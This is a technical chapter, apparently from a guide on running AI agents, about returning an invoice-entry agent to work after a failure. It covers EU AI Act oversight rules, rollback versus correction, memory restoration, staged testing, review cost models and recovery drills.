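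Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Invoice entry is not listed among the high-risk uses, so the article probably does not apply to the invoice agent. It could apply if the same company used an agent to choose whom to hire.

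The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
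- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the company using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A permission request that people approve by reflex would be weak evidence of effective oversight, although the Act sets no minimum share of mistakes that a supervisor must catch. A pause button alone is also not enough to meet the requirement for a safe state. If an agent stops after submitting an invoice but before checking the result, someone still has to find out what happened to the invoice.

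Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

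## Returning the agent to work after a change

After a clerk withdraws the wrong invoice and hands the session back, the agent still has the weakness that caused the mistake and will probably press Save on the next invoice too. The operator has to make a correction before the agent resumes normal work, and the right one depends on the cause.

| Cause | What may help | What won't help |
|---|---|---|
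| The portal has moved its fields | Adapt or relearn the skill | An earlier version of the agent |
| Save now submits | Change the procedure and the permissions for Save | An earlier version of the agent |
| A supplier writes 1.250,00 | Correct the code or the supplier's record | An earlier version of the agent |
| A new prompt or model made the agent worse | Correct the prompt or return to the earlier version | Relearning the portal |
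| The agent stored a false note | Correct the note or restore an earlier memory | An earlier model with the same memory |

### When an earlier version helps

Restoring last month's version of the agent is quick, but that version worked on the portal as it was last month. If the portal's owner changed the Save button last night, every earlier version will press it and get the same result as the current one.

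If the operator has copies of the old and new portals, it can run the current and earlier versions of the agent on both to find out whether the new portal or the agent's last update caused the errors. If both versions enter 98% of test invoices correctly in the old portal and 70% in the new one, the new portal is the problem, and rolling back the agent won't help. If the earlier version scores 98% on both portals and the current one scores 80% on both, the update is the problem.

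*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for conventional prediction models. A model should be retrained if the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. But if a faulty data feed only makes the relation appear to have changed, retraining on that data makes the model worse, and the operator should restore the earlier version. The paper's system puts each retrained model through two trial stages and restores the old one if the new one fails. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, it doesn't retrain until the data recover or a time limit expires.

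Across 13 data streams, no other method ranked significantly differently from the study's own. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stages, and with them the rollback, improved the result on 11 streams. A trial keeps the outdated model in use for longer, which is a disadvantage if the world has changed. But the study counted every wrong prediction as equally bad, whereas a bad update could cause an invoice agent to send payments that nobody can recover.

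*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) defines an agent's version as including its prompt, memory, tools, controlling code and permissions as well as its model. Restoring only some of these can produce a combination that nobody has tested, while restoring all of them removes anything useful the agent has learned since, such as a note that the Save button now submits the form. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't withdraw an invoice the agent has already submitted.

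A small correction is sometimes better than a rollback. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank moved a support agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The new model did not look up customer data before answering unless the prompt told it to. One added instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers than the GPT-4.1 version.

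### Adapting skills or learning them again

If the portal has changed, the operator can keep the agent's skill library and change how the agent chooses its next action. Chen and colleagues, who built SkillShift-Bench to test skills on changed websites, propose a method for this called MPCR (Masked Prior-Guided Candidate Reranking). At each step:

1. The model proposes two actions, which can be ordinary clicks or stored skills.
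2. A program checks whether each action's target is on the page, visible, enabled and free of anything that blocks it.
3. The program scores the actions for relevance, likely progress and feasibility, and subtracts points for risk.
4. The model compares the two actions, with these results in view, and picks one. If its answer is unclear, the higher score decides.

With GPT-5 mini and the skill-learning method ASI, average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%. Both agents used the same library of skills learned on the old versions of the sites.

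| Website | Without MPCR | With MPCR |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Old version, restyled | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Old version with pop-up | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| New version | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| New version, restyled | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| New version with pop-up | 17.8% | 20.0% |

MPCR recovered only half a point of the ten points this agent lost in the move to the new version. It helped most with pop-ups on the old version. MPCR worked better with AWM, which stores skills as written instructions, and raised its success on the new version of Magento from 49.1% to 57.0%.

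In a further test on Magento, most of the improvement came from having the model compare two proposals. The success rate was 32.7% with the model's first proposal, 37.0% when it compared two proposals without the page checks, and 39.2% with the full method. Choosing between the checked proposals at random gave only 8.1%.

MPCR would do little to keep the invoice agent from wrongly pressing the new Save button. The method checks whether an action is possible on the current page, and the button passes every check because it is visible, enabled and apparently relevant.

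The alternative is to learn the skills again on the new version. Chen and colleagues compared the two on Magento, but only with restyling or a pop-up added to the new version:

| Skills | New version, restyled | New version with pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on the old version | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| Relearned on the new version | 35.1% | 14.9% |
| Learned on the old version, with MPCR | 37.7% | 18.4% |

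They conclude that relearning doesn't remove the need to adapt during a run. This is plausible for a pop-up, which no stored skill can cover in advance. But judging by the percentages, there were 114 tasks, so the gaps between relearning and MPCR are three and four tasks. The comparison also leaves out the new version without further changes, where relearning is most likely to help. An operator facing an ordinary redesign still has reason to try relearning on a copy of the portal.

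If relearning means training the model, the training data should still include the old examples. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to operate support screens at the company T-Tech. Trained on 170,000 recorded examples, the model chose correctly in 14.9% of the cases where staff had rejected an earlier suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrections raised this to 25.7% and left accuracy on ordinary cases at 71%. With 40,000 corrections and only 40,000 ordinary examples, accuracy on ordinary cases fell to 59%.

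### Correcting the prompt or the memory

The correction for German amounts should be narrower than an instruction to "treat commas as decimal marks", which would fix 1.250,00 but turn the English 1,250.00 into 1.25. Storing each supplier's number format and applying it with ordinary code is safer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in language-model applications, where additions to a prompt had mixed effects on output format, use of sources and instruction following.

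A false note in the agent's memory may already have affected other information it stored. According to *Always-On Agents*, systems that replace an outdated fact rarely re-examine the summaries and skills derived from it. For example, if the agent noted that a supplier uses the English format and built a skill on that note, correcting only the note may leave the skill wrong.

The operator could restore the whole memory instead. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, save a complete copy of an agent's long-term memory each time it changes, with a short description of the change. A user can then ask in plain language to go back, for example to the time before a trip to Paris. The software searches the descriptions once by matching words and once by similarity of meaning, and combines the two rankings:

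$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{words}}(v)}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{meaning}}(v)}.$$

Here $r$ is the position of version $v$ in each ranking, and 60 is the usual constant. A version ranked third in both rankings scores 0.032, while one ranked first in one and 20th in the other scores 0.029. Another model then reorders the highest-scoring versions. The software restores the top version and deletes all later ones.

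This search often picks the wrong version. The right version came first for 20.5% of requests on one set of long conversations and 33.4% on another (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 39.4%). It was among the first five results for 38.9% and 60.2%, respectively. Restoring a version also deletes the later ones, so the operator should choose from a dated list, which ChronoMem allows, and keep a separate copy of the current memory.

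The restored memory was useful. Su and colleagues had three small models process a whole conversation, rolled the memory back, and asked questions that the models should answer as if the later part had never happened. On the second set, the models answered 45% to 55% correctly, compared with 31% to 36% when they only searched for relevant memories. When the memory was left unchanged and the models were told to act as if it had been rolled back, they answered at most 1.2% correctly. Larger models may follow that instruction better, but removing a false note is safer than asking an agent to ignore it.

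A full restore also discards correct notes. If the agent stored one false note on Monday and forty useful ones by Friday, the operator should correct just the false one. A full restore makes more sense when nobody knows how many notes are wrong.

### Returning in stages

A corrected agent needs testing before it submits invoices again, and each kind of test can miss something.

| Stage | Misread German amount | Save that also submits |
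|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded invoices | Caught if the set includes German invoices | Missed, because the record contains the old portal |
| Preview actions without carrying them out | Caught if someone checks the amounts | Missed, because nobody presses the button |
| Run on a test copy of the portal | Caught by comparing the stored amounts | Caught if the copy includes the redesign |
| Release a small share of real work | Caught if the checks use the purchase order | Caught after one invoice |

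GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends much the same order for automated workflows: reports only, then previews, then real writes to a safe copy where previews aren't enough, and finally production. It also advises storing what the workflow predicted at the time. For the invoice agent, this means saving the amount it would have submitted, and doing so before a clerk enters the right one.

For the replay, Lonkar proposes freezing the corrected agent and then testing it on fresh cases that played no part in the correction. The operator sets the limits beforehand. If $\Delta$ is the change in a success rate, the new version must satisfy

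$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_k \ge -\varepsilon_k \text{ for every protected task } k.$$

The operator might require that success on German invoices rise by at least 15 points ($\delta$) and that success on English ones fall by no more than half a point ($\varepsilon$). Success on the protected tasks, here the English invoices, should always be compared with that of the same fixed version of the agent. Otherwise five updates in a row could each pass while losing half a point, for a total loss of 2.5 points. Mandatory rules, such as those on permissions, apply regardless of the scores. Lonkar has not tested the scheme on a real agent.

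A few successes are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 50 invoices without a mistake, that limit is 6%, and it takes about 300 to bring it below 1%.

New checks need a trial run too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a working agent's monitor, which at first only recorded its alarms. On its first run it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence that the corrected monitor rarely raises false alarms, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure.

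The changed agent then handles a small share of real work. Gupta and colleagues launched each new version of Nubank's card-delivery agent to 1% of customers and then increased the share. They tracked customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent passed a customer to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests a share of 5% to 10% for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old prompt immediately if results get worse.

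The operator should return a share of the invoices in the new layout to the invoice agent, for instance the first 50, rather than a share of all invoices. If 2% of invoices have the new layout, releasing 1% of 10,000 invoices gives the agent only two of them. Even with a 20% error rate, it would get both right 64% of the time.

The limit for withdrawing the agent also has to be set in advance, because people find reasons to continue once they have seen the results. If the rule is to withdraw the agent after a second wrong invoice among those 50, an agent with a 20% error rate is almost always withdrawn, one with a 5% rate is withdrawn 72% of the time, and one with a 1% rate 9% of the time. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the agent, and a single duplicate submission should stop it at once.

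Operators can spot some warning signs without knowing the right answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests withdrawing a new version when its pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. A clerk's corrections are a less clear sign, because 37% of rejected suggestions at T-Tech were due to staff preferences or optional steps. The operator should therefore count wrong invoices rather than all edits.

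T-Tech's deployment comes closest to combining rollback, human takeover and return to work. The system first recorded how staff worked, then proposed actions for them to approve. Next, it acted when a second model was confident enough, with a person still approving the last step. Finally, it completed some sessions alone. If the quality measures for one type of request get worse, only that type goes back to the stage where staff approve suggestions. The developers then retrain on recent data, reset the confidence thresholds and release it again. In normal operation, the system completed 45% of sessions alone and cut staff time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in quality. Those figures cover the automation as a whole and don't measure how well the return to work goes after a failure.

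### What 10,000 invoices would cost

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices, 200 of which have a new layout, and it gets 20% of those 200 wrong. Without review, 40 of the 200 will be wrong.

A detector flags 80% of the new invoices and 3% of the others, so a clerk receives 160 new invoices and 294 familiar ones, or 454 in total. If flags and mistakes are independent, the flagged invoices include 32 of the 40 mistakes, and the other eight go through without review. Nearly two thirds of the reviews are false alarms about familiar invoices, and only one review in 14 finds a mistake from the new layout. At three minutes each, the reviews take almost 23 hours.

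Let $d$ be the share of new invoices the detector flags, $f$ the share of familiar ones, and $r$ the share of mistakes the clerk catches when reviewing. Then

$$\text{reviews} = 200d + 9800f, \qquad \text{mistakes left} = 40\,(1-dr).$$

The table uses the earlier prices of 5 euros for a review and 200 euros for a mistake, or 20 euros if the company can reliably undo the mistake. The first row has $d = 0.8$, $f = 0.03$ and $r = 1$, and each later row changes only the values listed in it.

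| Case | Reviews | Mistakes left | Cost at €200 per mistake | Cost at €20 per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as described | 454 | 8 | €3,870 | €2,430 |
| No detector | 0 | 40 | €8,000 | €800 |
| Flags 50% of new invoices | 394 | 20 | €5,970 | €2,370 |
| Flags 95% of new invoices | 484 | 2 | €2,820 | €2,460 |
| Flags 1% of familiar invoices | 258 | 8 | €2,890 | €1,450 |
| Flags 10% of familiar invoices | 1,140 | 8 | €7,300 | €5,860 |
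| Clerk catches 90% | 454 | 11 | €4,510 | €2,494 |
| Clerk catches 50% | 454 | 24 | €7,070 | €2,750 |
| Exact rule for the new layout | 200 | 0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |

Familiar invoices outnumber new ones by 49 to 1, so a small change in the false alarm rate $f$ has a large effect. Cutting false alarms from 3% to 1% saves almost as much as raising detection from 80% to 95%. More false alarms could also make the clerk less careful, which the table treats as a separate change. When mistakes are expensive, the cheapest solution is a rule that holds every invoice in the new layout, once someone knows the layout exists.

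Doing nothing is cheapest when undo is reliable, but the company can only undo mistakes that somebody notices. If half go unnoticed and still cost 200 euros each, the average mistake costs 110 euros. The detector is then worthwhile again, because the total cost is 3,150 euros with it and 4,400 euros without it.

The assumption that flags and mistakes are independent matters even more. The detector leaves 40 of the new invoices unflagged, and the agent makes 40 mistakes, so the detector could flag anywhere from all of the mistakes to none of them. Some detectors flag the agent's correct work more often than its mistakes, as GEM's data suggested when the agent did better on inputs that looked more unusual.

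The example also leaves out mistakes on familiar invoices. If the agent gets 1% of those wrong, that adds 98 mistakes, and the detector sends only about three of them to the clerk. A detector for new layouts therefore can't replace the comparison with purchase orders.

*MADP* (2026) reports that an invoice system reached 98.5% accuracy when people reviewed 15% of the documents, compared with 85% for automation alone. If both figures count whole invoices and come from the same system, nine in ten reviewed invoices must have contained a mistake. Few error detectors are that precise, so a company should measure its own detector's precision before planning for a similar gain.

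The special reviews can stop once they find fewer than one mistake in 40 invoices, which is the break-even point if each mistake costs 200 euros. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no mistakes in about 120 checked invoices would support letting the agent process the layout normally again.

### Practising the recovery

Researchers have built few rollback mechanisms for agents and tested even fewer. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related systems. Of these, 269 addressed retrieval of stored information and 27 offered any rollback mechanism. In those 27, rollback can mean restoring the agent's own records, reversing a half-finished task, or offsetting an outside effect such as a payment. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey covers a selection of the literature, so the share of commercial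 products with rollback could be quite different.

Companies also seem to practise little for AI incidents. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a theCUBE Research study of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of them let an agent take high-risk actions without a person involved. But only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI, and eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. The sample is tiny, but companies that rely on people to step in should check that those people can do so.

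A drill for the invoice agent could use the test portal. Without warning the staff on duty, someone changes Save so that it submits, and the agent works through a batch of fictitious invoices. The operator then measures:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes from the first wrong submission to the first alarm |
| Stopping | Minutes from the alarm until no request can reach the portal |
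| Reconstruction | Share of the agent's submissions that staff can list from the logs |
| Repair | Share of wrong invoices withdrawn, and new duplicates created on the way |
| Continuity | Time until people can enter urgent invoices by hand |
| Return | Time until the corrected agent passes its tests, and its error rate afterwards |

The first two determine how much there is to repair. An agent that submits $v$ invoices an hour affects about

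$$N = v\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{stop}})$$

of them. At 60 an hour, 25 minutes to detect the problem and five to stop the agent leave 30 wrong submissions. If withdrawing each one takes a clerk six minutes, the repair takes three hours. Halving the detection time would save over an hour of that, while a faster restore of the agent's checkpoint would save none.

The checker should compare the results with a list of what was actually submitted, kept hidden from the agent and the staff. Otherwise the score would leave out any invoice missing from the logs. A second drill could keep the portal unchanged and plant a false note in the agent's memory, because staff who have practised only one kind of failure may apply the same remedy every time.

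The drill should continue until the agent is working again. In Faye's report, the analyst Dave Vellante recalls that companies used to test the switch to a backup system but neglect the switch back. For the invoice agent, switching back includes updating its records with the invoices that people entered by hand in the meantime. Otherwise, it may start by submitting them again.
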